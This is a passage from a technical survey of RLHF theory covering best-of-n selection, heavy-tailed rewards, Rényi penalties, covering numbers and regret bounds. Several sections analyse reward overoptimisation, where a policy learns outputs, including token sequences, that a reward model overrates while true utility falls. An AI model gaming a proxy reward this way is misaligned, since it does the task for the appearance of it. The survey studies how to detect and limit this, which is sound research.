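| 10,000 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 70.7 |

The tail hardly matters at n = 10, but at n = 10,000 the gain for power-law rewards is about eight times the gain for normally distributed rewards. Zhang and colleagues prove that for sub-Weibull rewards the gain grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ), which is √(log n) for θ = 2 and (log n)² for θ = 1/2. The gain for power-law rewards grows faster, like n^(1/3).

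Best-of-n can also produce a policy with a large proxy gain and a small KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues consider a rule that picks the largest of n values with probability c/log n and otherwise picks at random. Applied to responses, this rule keeps the KL divergence below c, while the gain for Weibull rewards with θ below 1 grows slowly but without limit as n increases. In the power-law example, using the best of a million responses 1% of the time raises the mean reward by 1.3 at a KL divergence of at most 0.13. This gain is about three times the sub-Gaussian limit, but it requires an average of 10,000 samples per answer.

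Zhang and colleagues conclude from the (log n)^(1/θ) bound that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart effects under sub-Weibull rewards. But the bound applies only to the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues consider selecting responses whose proxy reward U is above a threshold. Their Theorem 5 shows that if the error is independent of the utility V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the selected responses approaches the average under π_ref as the threshold rises.

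Suppose half of all responses are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0), and the proxy reward U is V plus an independent error that exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for t above 1. Among responses with U of at least 2, 89% are good. This share falls to 58% at a threshold of 10 and 51% at 100, because the highest scores come almost entirely from the error, which is equally common in good and bad responses. With standard normal errors, the share instead rises from 87% at a threshold of 2 to 98% at 4. Best-of-n amounts to a mixture of such thresholds, with more weight on high ones as n grows. Under heavy-tailed errors, its true performance therefore also returns to that of π_ref, even if the proxy reward grows slowly.

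### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger reward model, which the policy never trained against, stood in for true utility. Reward models usually appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues made the tail heavy by replacing each score r with sign(r)·|r|^κ for κ = 6, 8 or 10. This keeps the order of the scores but changes their spacing. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004.

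Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the Rényi penalty penalizing large probability ratios more heavily. This is plausible, but every run used a penalty weight of β = 1. D_α never decreases as α increases, so with equal weights a Rényi penalty is at least as large as the KL penalty for any given policy. Some or all of the added stability could therefore come from a larger penalty overall. A KL run with a larger β would help separate the two explanations.

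It is also unclear how much the heavy tail affected training. The original version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With four responses per prompt, as here, the result can't exceed about 1.7, however extreme the raw reward is. If the experiments kept this step, the optimiser received bounded rewards.

The evidence that the transformed scores had a heavy upper tail is also weak. Zhang and colleagues report the average of e^(tr) at t = −0.4, which rose from 1.8 to 5.8 million in the KL run for κ = 8. Because t is negative, very low scores dominate this average, while the theorems about reward gains concern very high ones.

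A robustness check instead added heavy-tailed Weibull noise to the rewards. Rényi penalties again gave stable curves, but the listed settings include no run with a KL penalty, so the check doesn't show that a KL penalty would have done worse.

In another experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to produce sequences of token numbers that an 8-billion-parameter reward model overrated. The reward model received these numbers directly, without the prompt, so the sequences did not have to be meaningful text. A second reward model scored the decoded text. With the KL penalty, the second reward model's score rose and then fell, while the first's kept rising. With α = 2 or α = 4, both scores rose and levelled off.

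This test is closer to a real failure because nobody altered the scores. But all runs again used β = 1, and another reward model's scores may be unreliable on text that could be nonsense. The reported tails also differ by penalty, so they describe the rewards of trained policies, whereas the theorems depend on the tail under π_ref.

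## Finite reward classes and what can replace them

A network's weights vary continuously, so training could produce infinitely many reward functions, and a theorem that assumes |R| < ∞ does not apply as stated. The fix is routine for most of the proofs described so far, because they use finiteness only in the union bound, where a finite set of representatives can replace the infinite class. Some other results depend on finiteness or something close to it, and online learning needs a different measure of the class's complexity.

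### A finite list that represents an infinite class

The covering number N(ε) is the length of the shortest list of functions such that every r in R differs from a single function on the list by at most ε on every prompt and response.

Let r° be the function on the list nearest to r̂. The two assign reward differences that are at most 2ε apart. The slope of log σ never exceeds 1, so the log-probability of each label changes by at most 2ε when r° replaces r̂, and the square root of the likelihood ratio changes by a factor of at most e^ε. In the earlier proof the product of these square roots over the data was at least 1 for r̂. For r° it is therefore at least e^(−nε). The union bound now has to cover only the N(ε) functions on the list, and it gives

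H²(r°) ≤ 2·log(N(ε)/δ)/n + 2ε.

Returning from r° to r̂ adds at most ε/2 to the square root of H². The last term comes from discretisation, and we can make it as small as we like by using a longer list. With ε = 1/n, this term is 2/n, which has the same effect as making the list e times as long.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* bounds the gap between the average loss on the data and its expected value, which is another common approach. Using the list adds 4ε to the bound, because replacing a function with the nearest one on the list can change the average loss by 2ε and the expected loss by another 2ε.

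A cover has to be accurate everywhere, even on responses that almost never occur. The brackets that Zhan and colleagues put around preference probabilities can relax this requirement, because we can measure their width on average over the data instead of at the worst point. The upper function gives every label at least as much probability as r̂ does, so its product is still at least 1 and the factor e^(−nε) disappears. But its two "probabilities" add up to slightly more than 1, which adds a small error. If we do measure width at the worst point, the midpoints of brackets of width 2ε form a cover with error ε, so the covering number at ε is never larger than the bracketing number at 2ε. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* uses this fact.

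### Linear rewards

For linear rewards r_θ(x,y) = ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩ we can write the list down. Suppose the features have norm at most L and the parameters norm at most B. Moving θ by a distance s changes no reward by more than L·s, and (1 + 2B/s)^d points are enough to come within s of every θ in a d-dimensional ball of radius B. Setting s = 1/(L·n) gives

log N(1/n) ≤ d·log(1 + 2BLn).

So log|R| becomes about d·log n, and the 1/n rate survives with an extra logarithm.

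The usefulness of this bound depends on d. For a reward range of 5 (2BL = 5), a million comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound on H² is 0.003 with 100 features, which allows a typical error of about 0.06 in a preference probability. With 4,096 features, a plausible width for a language model's last layer, the bound is 0.13 and the typical error could be as large as 0.36. A hundred million comparisons would reduce that limit on the error to 0.04.

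The same kind of term appears in the work of Li and colleagues, whose learner observes true rewards on a sample of prompts. They show that the true parameter is the only stationary point of the training objective within radius R once the number of prompts exceeds a constant times log(1/ρ) + d·log(432RC⁵/σ²). Here ρ is the failure probability, C the upper limit on feature norms, and σ a lower limit on how much the features vary in every direction. Exact recovery is possible because the labels have no noise.

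They also derive a bound from uniform stability, without counting functions. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example barely changes its output, and such an algorithm cannot fit its training sample much better than it fits new data. The gap they derive is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, for the empirical optimum. Gradient ascent with T steps adds a term of order T^(−1/4), and the stochastic version adds one of order T^(−1/8) instead. This approach is attractive for large networks because it depends on the algorithm rather than on everything the algorithm might have produced. But the analysis covers only linear rewards and assumes that the feature vectors of the possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent, which allows at most d responses per prompt, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features, even the possible one-token responses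 would exceed that limit.

### Covers need bounded rewards

If there are finitely many prompts and responses, as there are for any real model, a reward class with a finite cover is bounded. A learner that replaces a finite class with a cover is therefore still assuming bounded rewards. Each function in the cover has a largest absolute value, and every candidate reward lies within ε of some function in the cover. No candidate's absolute value can then exceed the largest of these values by more than ε. A class that contains r, 2r, 10r and so on, for a nonzero r, is unbounded and so has no finite cover.

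The converse also holds, but it is of little use because log N(ε) can be enormous. If the class contains every function from M prompt–response pairs to [0, R_max], then log N(ε) is about M·log(R_max/(2ε)), and strings of ten tokens alone make M about 10⁴⁷.

Covering preference probabilities instead of rewards can give a finite cover even when rewards are unbounded. For two responses whose reward difference can be any real number, the preference probabilities fill the interval between 0 and 1, and fifty of them are enough to come within 0.01 of every other. The maximum-likelihood step can therefore work without a bound on rewards, even for some infinite classes. But the next step of the proof still requires a bound, because it converts probabilities into reward differences and needs κ to be finite.

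### Counting the weights a computer can store

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every reward model comes from a finite class, as the finite-class assumption requires. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has at most 2^(1.12 × 10¹¹) settings, so log|R| is at most 7.8 × 10¹⁰.

With a million comparisons, log|R|/n is about 78,000. The theorem bounds H² by about 155,000, although H² cannot exceed 2. Lowering the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.6 × 10¹³ comparisons.

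The count includes many settings that compute the same function. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged. In a network with 32 layers of 11,000 hidden units, counting all such reorderings as one setting reduces log|R| by only about 3 million, or 0.004%. Storing each weight in four bits reduces log|R| to 1.9 × 10¹⁰, and training only ten million 16-bit weights while freezing the rest reduces it to 1.1 × 10⁸. With a million comparisons, none of these changes gives a bound below 2.

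The finite-precision defence works better for a linear head on a frozen network. With 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, log|R| is about 45,000 and the bound on H² is 0.09, close to the 0.13 from the covering argument. Finite precision therefore helps mainly where the covering argument already gives a useful bound.

A more promising idea is to weight the candidates unequally. The union bound gives each function the same share, δ/|R|, of the allowed failure probability. It could instead give function r a share δ·p(r), for any weights p(r) that sum to one and are fixed before seeing the data. The bound then contains log(1/p(r̂)) in place of log|R|, and the class may even be infinite, provided we can list its members. If the trained model r̂ has a description of 100,000 bits in a code chosen in advance, log(1/p(r̂)) is about 69,000, however many other models the class contains. It is hard to find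 a code that gives trained reward models such short descriptions.

### When the true reward is not on the list

Shrinking the class improves the bound but makes realizability harder to believe. If the class has a million candidates, one of them has to match the true reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. That function describes what people want for every prompt and response, so nobody would expect to find it on such a list. A much larger class loosens the bound only a little, because the bound depends on log|R|, which is about 69 even for a class with 2^100 members. But a grid of parameter values, however fine, will almost surely miss the true value.

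So suppose the best candidate r° differs from r⋆ by at most ε everywhere, after we allow for a constant per prompt. The covering argument already handled a finite list that misses its target by ε, and it added 2ε to H². A slightly finer argument does better. The expected value of P_r⋆/P_r° on one label is at most e^(ε²), so by Markov's inequality the product of these ratios over n labels exceeds e^(nε²)/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ this gives

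H²(r̂) ≤ 2·log(|R|/δ)/n + log(1/δ)/n + ε².

In a cover, ε was ours to choose and could shrink as n grew. Here it is fixed, and no amount of data removes the last term. Carried through the rest of the earlier proof, it adds

C·κ²·ε²/(2β)

to the regularised gap. With R_max = 1, C = β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.13, which one could live with. With R_max = 5 the same ε adds about 113, when the gap cannot exceed 25 anyway. A misspecified class can do this much harm because maximum likelihood looks for the best fit to the preference probabilities. Where σ is flat, a candidate can fit those almost as well as r° does and still be far off in reward.

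In online learning the error also accumulates. A constant loss of 0.01 per round adds up to 100 over 10,000 rounds. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. They observe that the KL penalty changes the policy the learner is compared against, so the usual conditions on misspecification don't carry over directly, and they formulate new ones. Their bounds show explicitly how the loss depends on the misspecification and reduce to known results when the class contains the true reward. Their learners fit rewards by regression and are optimistic, meaning that they favour responses whose rewards are uncertain.

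### Regret that stays bounded forever

The theorems so far would still hold, with only their constants changed, if a cover replaced the finite class. The structure of the class matters more for a result in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* about regret, the sum of a learner's losses over all rounds of online learning. The paper defines temperature-zero regret, where the loss is the true reward lost by giving the response that the fitted reward ranks highest instead of the truly best one. It proves that, under two conditions, greedy online RLHF, which refits the reward after each comparison and samples from the resulting π_r, keeps this regret below a fixed constant, however many rounds there are. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons, the expected loss shrinks exponentially in n.

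Each of the two conditions, compactness and a margin, can hold for an infinite class. Compactness here implies that the class has a finite cover for every ε and includes the limits of its convergent sequences. The margin condition requires that, for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, one response beats every other by at least m.

The proof turns these conditions into a minimum price for mistakes:

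1. If two reward functions differ by less than m/2 everywhere, they choose the same best response. The winner leads by at least m under the first function, and moving to the second can reduce that lead by less than m.
2. By compactness, finitely many functions come within m/8 of all the others. Each function in the class therefore shares its choices with one of these, and the whole class contains only finitely many rules for choosing a response.
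3. Two different rules disagree on a set of prompts with positive probability. Since there are finitely many pairs of rules, one of these probabilities, q, is the smallest. Each disagreement costs at least m, so every wrong rule costs at least m·q on average.
4. Compactness also implies that every function with a wrong rule has an expected logistic loss at least some γ > 0 above that of the true reward. Once the average loss on the data is close enough to its expected value for all candidates at once, the learner must have the right rule.

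The chance that step 4 fails after t rounds is at most of order e^(−ct), and the sum of these chances over all t is finite, which gives the constant.

So the formal condition is compactness with a margin, but the argument relies on having finitely many decision rules. A finite class wouldn't need the margin, because it has only finitely many possible losses, and the smallest positive one is automatically a lower bound on every positive loss.

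Without a margin, an infinite reward class may have no uniform bound on total regret, even if it is compact. Suppose the reward difference θ between two responses can be anything from −1 to 1, and each round supplies one comparison of the two. If θ is small, the learner still picks the wrong response after t comparisons with probability of about Φ(−|θ|√t/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Adding up the losses gives a total regret of roughly 2/|θ|. This is finite for each θ but grows without bound as θ approaches 0, from 20 at θ = 0.1 to 200 at θ = 0.01.

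The margin condition also means that the theorem is informative only for classes that break up into separate pieces. Suppose a continuous path within the class leads from one reward function to another. By step 1, neighbouring functions on the path choose the same response, so the choice can't change anywhere along it. Such paths connect all the linear functions with parameters in a ball, and all the networks with weights in a box. The paper proves that bounded linear and neural classes of this kind can meet the compactness condition. But if one of them also met the margin condition, all its members would agree on the best response to almost every prompt, and there would be nothing to learn.

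The paper's simulation illustrates this. It fits a 5 × 5 matrix with entries between 0 and 1. This class includes the zero matrix, under which all six possible responses tie, so the paper acknowledges that the class violates the margin condition, though the true reward satisfies it. A script tried 47 random problems before finding one whose best response always led by at least 0.2. The simulated regret still behaved as the theorem predicts. Online, it stopped growing after about 100 rounds. With a fixed dataset, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.88 versus 0.66 on a logarithmic scale).

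A weaker theorem explains this. Step 1 needs a margin for only one of the two functions. If the true reward has margin m, every candidate within m/2 of it leads to the correct choice. With finitely many prompts, the candidates further away form a compact set, and their expected losses exceed that of the true reward by at least some positive amount. The chance of a wrong choice therefore shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the true reward. The theorem applies to ordinary connected classes, but it gives no single constant that holds for every true reward.

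Whether even the true reward has a margin is doubtful for language models. Changing a comma or a synonym in the best response typically gives another response that is almost as good. The paper defends the condition by arguing that people may be unable to tell very similar options apart. That seems to me to count against the condition, since it means that the best response has many rivals within any given margin. — 

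The constants are a further obstacle.

 

With pairwise comparisons and centred rewards of at most 1 in absolute value, the chance of error with a fixed dataset falls by a factor of e for every 928/γ² comparisons, or about 9 million if γ = 0.01. Online, the learner samples from its own policies instead of π_ref, and the proof multiplies γ by e^(−4/β) to account for this. For β = 0.1, the constant that bounds the regret is then above 10³⁷ times the largest possible loss in a round. The bound holds for any number of rounds, but it is too large to be informative about any run that could take place.

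### Why online learning needed more than log|R|

With a fixed dataset that covers the relevant responses, log|R| is the only measure of the class that the bounds need. Wu and colleagues (2025), for example, prove that

n ≥ 6·(1/β)·e^(2/β+1)·C·log(|R|/δ)/ε

comparisons bring the regularised gap below ε for rewards in [0, 1]. With β = C = 1 and log(|R|/δ) = 20, a gap of 0.1 takes about 24,000.

An online learner chooses its own data, and then a small class can still be hard to learn. Suppose there are a million possible responses and a million candidate reward functions, each of which gives 1 to a single response and 0 to all the others. Here log|R| is only 13.8. But a learner that observes the reward of one response per round has to try about half a million of them, on average, before it finds the good one. Each failure rules out one candidate and reveals nothing else. (With a fixed dataset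 drawn evenly from all the responses, the cost appears in the coverage constant, which is a million for the policy that always gives the best response.)

The eluder dimension measures this difficulty. In the version that Wang and colleagues (2023) use, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs x_1, x_2, … such that, for some ε' ≥ ε and each i, the class contains two functions f and g with

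√(Σ_(j<i) (f(x_j) − g(x_j))²) ≤ ε' and |f(x_i) − g(x_i)| ≥ ε'.

So at every step, two candidates that nearly agree on all the inputs seen so far disagree on the next one. The eluder dimension in the example is 999,999, one less than the number of functions. For linear rewards it is about d, because d suitably chosen inputs determine a linear function.

In Wang and colleagues (2023), the eluder dimension limits how often the algorithm has to request comparisons. Each request requires a number of repeated comparisons proportional to the dimension, so the total grows with the square of the dimension. Their bound doesn't include |R|. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* uses a bracketing number for the statistical error and a quantity related to the eluder dimension for exploration, and obtains regret of order √T over T rounds.

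For neural networks the eluder dimension can be enormous. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) proves that for ReLU functions of d inputs it is at least

(R/(4ε))^(d/2),

where R sets the scale of the functions. A ReLU function computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and replaces negative results by zero, so it is a network with a single unit. For R = 1, ε = 0.1 and 100 inputs, the lower bound is about 8 × 10¹⁹. Yet such a function has only 101 parameters, and the logarithm of its covering number is of the order of a few hundred. The reason is the same as in the example with a million responses. A ReLU unit can be zero everywhere except in a small region around one point, and in high dimensions there is room for an exponential number of such regions. For deep networks with bounded weights, covering numbers are larger but still manageable to compute, and *Covering Numbers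 for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) proves lower bounds on them.

The eluder dimension describes the worst possible order of inputs, so a large value doesn't mean that learning will be slow in practice. But a large value does make a regret bound proportional to the dimension useless for neural reward models.

### Removing the eluder dimension

Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a greedy learner that adds no bonus for exploration. They proved that its regret, now in terms of the regularised gap, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T, but their bound is proportional to the eluder dimension. Wang and colleagues (2026) trace its full dependence on β and find a factor of (1/β)·e^(2/β). They then prove, for the same algorithm, a bound of order

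(1/β)·e^(2/β)·log T·log(|R|·T/δ).

The new bound has a factor of log T where the earlier one had the eluder dimension. The algorithm is unchanged, so the eluder dimension was an artifact of the earlier proof.

The new argument is easiest to follow when the learner observes rewards directly. The regularised gap in round t is at most 1/β times the mean squared error of r̂ under some policy of the form π_r. Because r̂ is fit to past data, its squared errors under all earlier policies add up to at most 72·log(2|R|T³/δ), so their average is at most that amount divided by t − 1. With rewards in [0, 1], a policy of the form π_r gives each response at most e^(2/β) times the probability that any earlier policy gave it, so the error in round t is at most e^(2/β) times the average error so far. Summing 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives a factor of log T.

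The penalty keeps the learner from moving to responses it has hardly ever sampled. In the example with a million responses, let π_ref be uniform. With β = 1, even the best policy gives the good response less than three times in a million, so the learner loses almost nothing by failing to find it. With β = 0.05, the best policy gives it 99.8% of the time, and the learner loses about 0.3 per round until it finds it. The learner then has to search, and the factor e^(2/β), about 2 × 10¹⁷, is easily large enough to allow for that search.

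A learner with an exploration bonus has a regret bound of order (1/β)·d_E·log(|R|·T/δ), where d_E is the eluder dimension. Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller when d_E exceeds e^(2/β)·log T, which is about 13.8·e^(2/β) for a million rounds.

| β | e^(2/β)·log T |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 × 10⁵ |
| 0.1 | 6.7 × 10⁹ |
| 0.05 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10¹⁷⁴ |

For linear rewards with 4,096 features, the greedy bound is better only when β is above about 0.35. For a single ReLU unit with 100 inputs, the greedy bound is better even at β = 0.05. At β = 0.005, the weight Fu and colleagues used in their experiments, both bounds are useless for such a unit.

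Wang and colleagues (2026) also improve the results for general preferences, which do not require a reward function to exist. The earlier proof gave a factor of (1/β)·e^(3/β) + (1/β)³·e^(9/β) in front of the eluder dimension, and theirs gives (1/β)·e^(1/β). At β = 1, the factor falls from about 8,100 to 2.7.

Their experiment compares a greedy learner with one that has an exploration bonus, over 5,000 rounds and a wide range of β. The greedy learner had lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate, and the learner with the bonus had lower regret when it was weak, as the bounds suggest. But the problem had only three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, so the experiment could not test how regret depends on the size or eluder dimension of the reward class. In a slightly larger linear simulation at β = 1, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the two kinds of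 learner performed about equally well, though the greedy one had slightly higher regret.

In both papers, a cover with ε = 1/T can replace the finite class. For linear rewards, the new bound becomes roughly (1/β)·e^(2/β)·d·(log T)². But for a whole network, log|R| is still too large for the bound to be useful. With seven billion 16-bit weights, β = 1 and a million rounds, the expression in the bound is about 8 × 10¹², while the regret over those rounds cannot exceed a million.

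## Guarantees proved for neural network reward models

A covering argument extends a theorem about finite lists of reward functions to a set of neural networks, but the extended theorem still assumes that one of those networks is the true reward. Theorems about neural reward models often make the weaker assumption that the true reward is smooth. Their proofs must then bound the approximation error, because small networks can't approximate every smooth function closely, as well as the estimation error, because large networks can fit noise in the labels.

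### Approximation and estimation

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds both errors for fully connected ReLU networks. The set of responses is fixed, and the reward of each response is a separate function of the prompt, which is a vector of d numbers between 0 and 1. Smoothness s means, roughly, that these functions have s bounded derivatives, so with s = 2 the slope can't change abruptly.

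Let L(r) be the expected logistic loss of a reward function r, and L_n(r) its average over the n comparisons. Since r̂ has the lowest L_n in the class,

L(r̂) − L(r⋆) ≤ 2·max_r |L_n(r) − L(r)| + min_r [L(r) − L(r⋆)],

where r ranges over the networks in the class. The first term is the estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample, and the second is the approximation error.

The logarithm of the covering number grows like the number of layers times the number of weights. If the width stays fixed, the number of weights is proportional to the number of layers, D, and the estimation error is of order D/√n. The approximation error falls like D^(−2s/d). Choosing D = n^(d/(2d+4s)) makes the two equal, and apart from logarithms both are then

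n^(−s/(2s+d)).

The mean squared error of the fitted rewards shrinks at the same rate.

Tightening the proof in two places gives a faster rate. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives 1/√n where the exponential-moment argument gives 1/n. It also assumes that if a network differs from the true reward by ε, its excess expected loss is of order ε, although near the minimum the excess is only of order ε². Making both changes squares each term in the bound, so the rate becomes n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

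Sun and colleagues prove this faster kind of rate in a setting closer to a language model. A fixed embedding turns each prompt and response into d numbers, which a sparse ReLU network with weights between −1 and 1 turns into a score. The same network scores both responses in a pair, so the rate depends on d rather than on 2d, the total count of numbers for the pair.

They also explain why such data can be informative. The leaderboard Chatbot Arena compared 130 language models in 1.7 million matchups, or about 26,000 per model, which is enough to score each model separately. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so a learner can score it sensibly only if responses with similar embeddings have similar rewards.

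### What the input dimension does

For s = 2 and n = 1,000,000 comparisons, the table shows n^(−s/(2s+d)) and how many times as much data is needed to halve it. The last column gives the same multiple for the faster rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

| d | Exponent s/(2s+d) | Value at n = 10⁶ | Data to halve it | Data to halve the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/7 | 0.14 | 128 times | 11 times |
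| 20 | 1/12 | 0.32 | 4,096 times | 64 times |
| 50 | 1/27 | 0.60 | 1.3 × 10⁸ times | 12,000 times |
| 4,096 | 1/2,050 | 0.993 | 10⁶¹⁷ times | 4 × 10³⁰⁸ times |

With 4,096 input coordinates, the learner gains almost nothing from a million comparisons, because smoothness only lets it generalise to nearby points. Cutting each coordinate's range in half divides the input space into 1,024 cells if there are 10 coordinates, but into about 10¹²³³ cells if there are 4,096, and nearly all of those contain no data.

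A smoother reward would improve the rate, because the exponent depends only on the ratio of s to d. But a reward with 4,096 inputs would need about 819 bounded derivatives to match the rate for 10 inputs.

Even at d = 10, the theorem of Luo and colleagues describes a trend rather than a usable bound. For a million comparisons and s = 2, it prescribes a network about a million units wide with 290,000 layers. The bound on the squared error contains the factor 81·d³·(log n)², so its leading term is about two million before any other constants. Their simulations suggest that far smaller networks are enough. With 10 inputs, two responses and 16,384 training comparisons, they tried widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, staying close to its minimum over a broad range of sizes.

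The standard reply to the dimension problem is that real data occupy only a small part of the input space. If embeddings of ordinary responses lie near a surface of dimension k, a suitable theorem could have k in its exponent instead of 4,096. Luo and colleagues cite results of this kind for other learning problems, including one for transformers, but their theorem and that of Sun and colleagues both use the full dimension d.

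This reply is plausible, since a language model's hidden states are far from random. But as the table shows, k would have to be very small. At k = 50, halving the error takes 12,000 times as much data even at the faster rate. A low dimension helps with fitting the reward, but it does not reduce the coverage problem. Training a policy against the reward model can push its responses off the surface containing the responses that labellers compared, and the bound applies only to points on that surface.

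### Where the reward bound comes back

Both theorems rely on a bounded reward, which Luo and colleagues assume explicitly. For Bradley–Terry preferences, their constant for converting excess loss into reward error is the slope constant κ from the earlier proof. They evaluate κ for reward differences up to c, the largest true reward, but differences can exceed c. In their simulation, the two responses' rewards always sum to zero and reach 2 and −2, so the difference can be 4. This raises κ from 9.5, its value at a difference of 2, to 57.

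The learned reward must also be bounded, but the printed proof doesn't bound it. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to every network in the class, using the range of the true reward. The class restricts only the weights, to between −1 and 1, so a network with 10 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units can output scores of nearly 2 × 10⁸. Clipping every network's output to the known range of the true reward would repair this step.

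Sun and colleagues allow extreme fitted scores and change the measure of error instead. The usual measure is the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, which a single badly scored pair can make huge. Suppose the truly better response wins 90% of the time and the network gives it a lead of 50. The predicted probability is off by only 0.1, but the KL divergence is about 4.7, and doubling the lead would roughly double it. Sun and colleagues cap each logarithm of a probability ratio at a constant B. With B = 2, the same pair contributes about 0.1, however large the lead becomes. The truncated measure still controls the squared Hellinger distance, so a small value shows that the predicted probabilities are accurate.

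Their rate depends on how often labellers see lopsided pairs. They require the probability of either outcome to fall below t for at most A·t^a of the compared pairs, with a between 0 and 1. The truncated risk then shrinks, up to logarithms and a factor for the depth of the network, like

n^(−(1+a)s/((1+a)s+d)).

This is the faster rate when a = 1, which the paper's other assumptions already allow. Its definition of smoothness includes a limit Q on the size of the reward, so every outcome has probability at least 1/(1 + e^(2Q)), and the condition holds with A = 1 + e^(2Q). The exponential dependence on the reward range therefore moves into the constant A, which multiplies the approximation error.

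When Sun and colleagues convert probabilities back into rewards, they replace κ with a separate factor for each pair, 1/(p(1 − p)), where p lies between the true and the predicted probability. The factor is 4 when p is 50% and about 1,000 when p is 99.9%. They conclude that labellers should compare responses with fairly similar rewards.

### When clear preferences help

Luo and colleagues conclude that clear preferences make learning easier. This seems to be the opposite lesson, but they address a different question. Their regret is the unregularised value gap of a policy that always gives the response with the highest fitted score, so a reward error matters only if it changes which response comes first. Such a change is less likely when the best response leads by a large margin, even though a large margin is harder to estimate.

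Their margin condition says that, for any rival, the best response's chance of winning exceeds ½ by t or less on at most c·t^q of prompts. (They write q as α/(1 − α).) If E is the mean squared error of the fitted rewards, they prove that the regret is at most of order

E^((1+q)/(3+q)).

Without a margin condition the exponent is 1/3, and it approaches 1 as q grows.

The proof is wasteful, and a small change improves it for every q. Where the reward errors are large, it charges the policy the whole reward range. But suppose the policy picks ŷ when y⋆ is best. Since ŷ has at least as high a fitted score, the true loss can't exceed the error on y⋆ plus the error on ŷ. If these errors add up to at most η, the loss is at most η and the prompt must be one where the best response leads by at most η. If they add up to more than η, the loss is at most the square of their sum divided by η. Averaging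 over prompts gives a regret of order η^(1+q) + E/η, and the best choice of η gives

E^((1+q)/(2+q)).

With no margin condition at all this is √E, which already matches or beats the published bound for every q up to 1.

Luo and colleagues give an example with q = 1, in which the best response's chance of winning is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across prompts. If E = 0.01, the published exponent gives a bound of 0.1, the same as the simple bound without a margin condition, and the improved exponent gives 0.046.

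For a language model, q may well be zero, for the same reason that a fixed margin is doubtful. The condition makes more sense when there are only a few distinct options.

Their second simulation doesn't settle how much margins matter. It replaces the preference probabilities of a random share of pairs with values between 0.4 and 0.6, and regret rises as that share grows. However, the true rewards stay the same, so a corrupted pair can have a nearly even preference even when one reward is much larger than the other. Under the margin condition, a nearly even preference means the two rewards are close, so choosing wrongly adds little regret.

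### Which responses the data connect

A learner must also be able to link responses that nobody compared directly. Luo and colleagues treat the menu as a graph and weight each pair of responses by its share of the comparisons. They measure the graph's connectivity by λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian matrix, which is zero if the graph falls into separate parts. Their bound on E is proportional to 1/λ₂. If one response appears in only a single comparison, 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to n, which cancels the benefit of more data about the others.

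With m responses, λ₂ can't exceed 2/(m − 1), and the bound also contains a factor of √m. For the 128,000 one-token responses of a Llama 3 model, the factors 1/λ₂ and √m together multiply the bound by at least 20 million. Luo and colleagues' list of separately scored responses therefore suits a small set of options but not free text. Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by making the response part of the network's input.

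Connectivity can be a misleading way to compare designs if it ignores reward differences. For the same eleven items with scores from 0 to 10, comparing every item with the worst gives λ₂ = 0.1, while comparing only neighbours gives 0.008, so the first design looks twelve times better. Weighting each pair by the slope of σ at its true reward difference reverses the ranking, making the neighbour design over 300 times better on the same kind of measure.

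Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, also name margin and connectivity as the two factors governing how many comparisons learning takes. They start from the distribution of winning and losing responses, without assuming a true reward exists. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model finds the closest preference probabilities that the reward class can express, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Pairs that never occur have no weight, so their fitted preferences depend entirely on the structure of the class.

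If winners and losers come independently from two distributions p₊ and p₋, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, with

r(x,y) = log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)).

This applies when a developer uses a strong model to write the winners and a weak one to write the losers. The reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to give a response. If the strong model is three times as likely to give it, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1, whether or not people prefer that response. The reward is infinite for any response that the strong model sometimes gives and the weak one never does.

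Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, apply this to a common way of building datasets. A developer samples N responses from a base model, takes the best as the winner and pairs it with a loser. In their simplest version the loser is an independent sample from the base model. If no single response is very likely, the reward that Bradley–Terry fitting recovers is then

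(N − 1)·log u + constant,

where u is the share of the base model's responses that are worse than this one. The order of the responses is right for every N, but the sizes of the differences depend on N.

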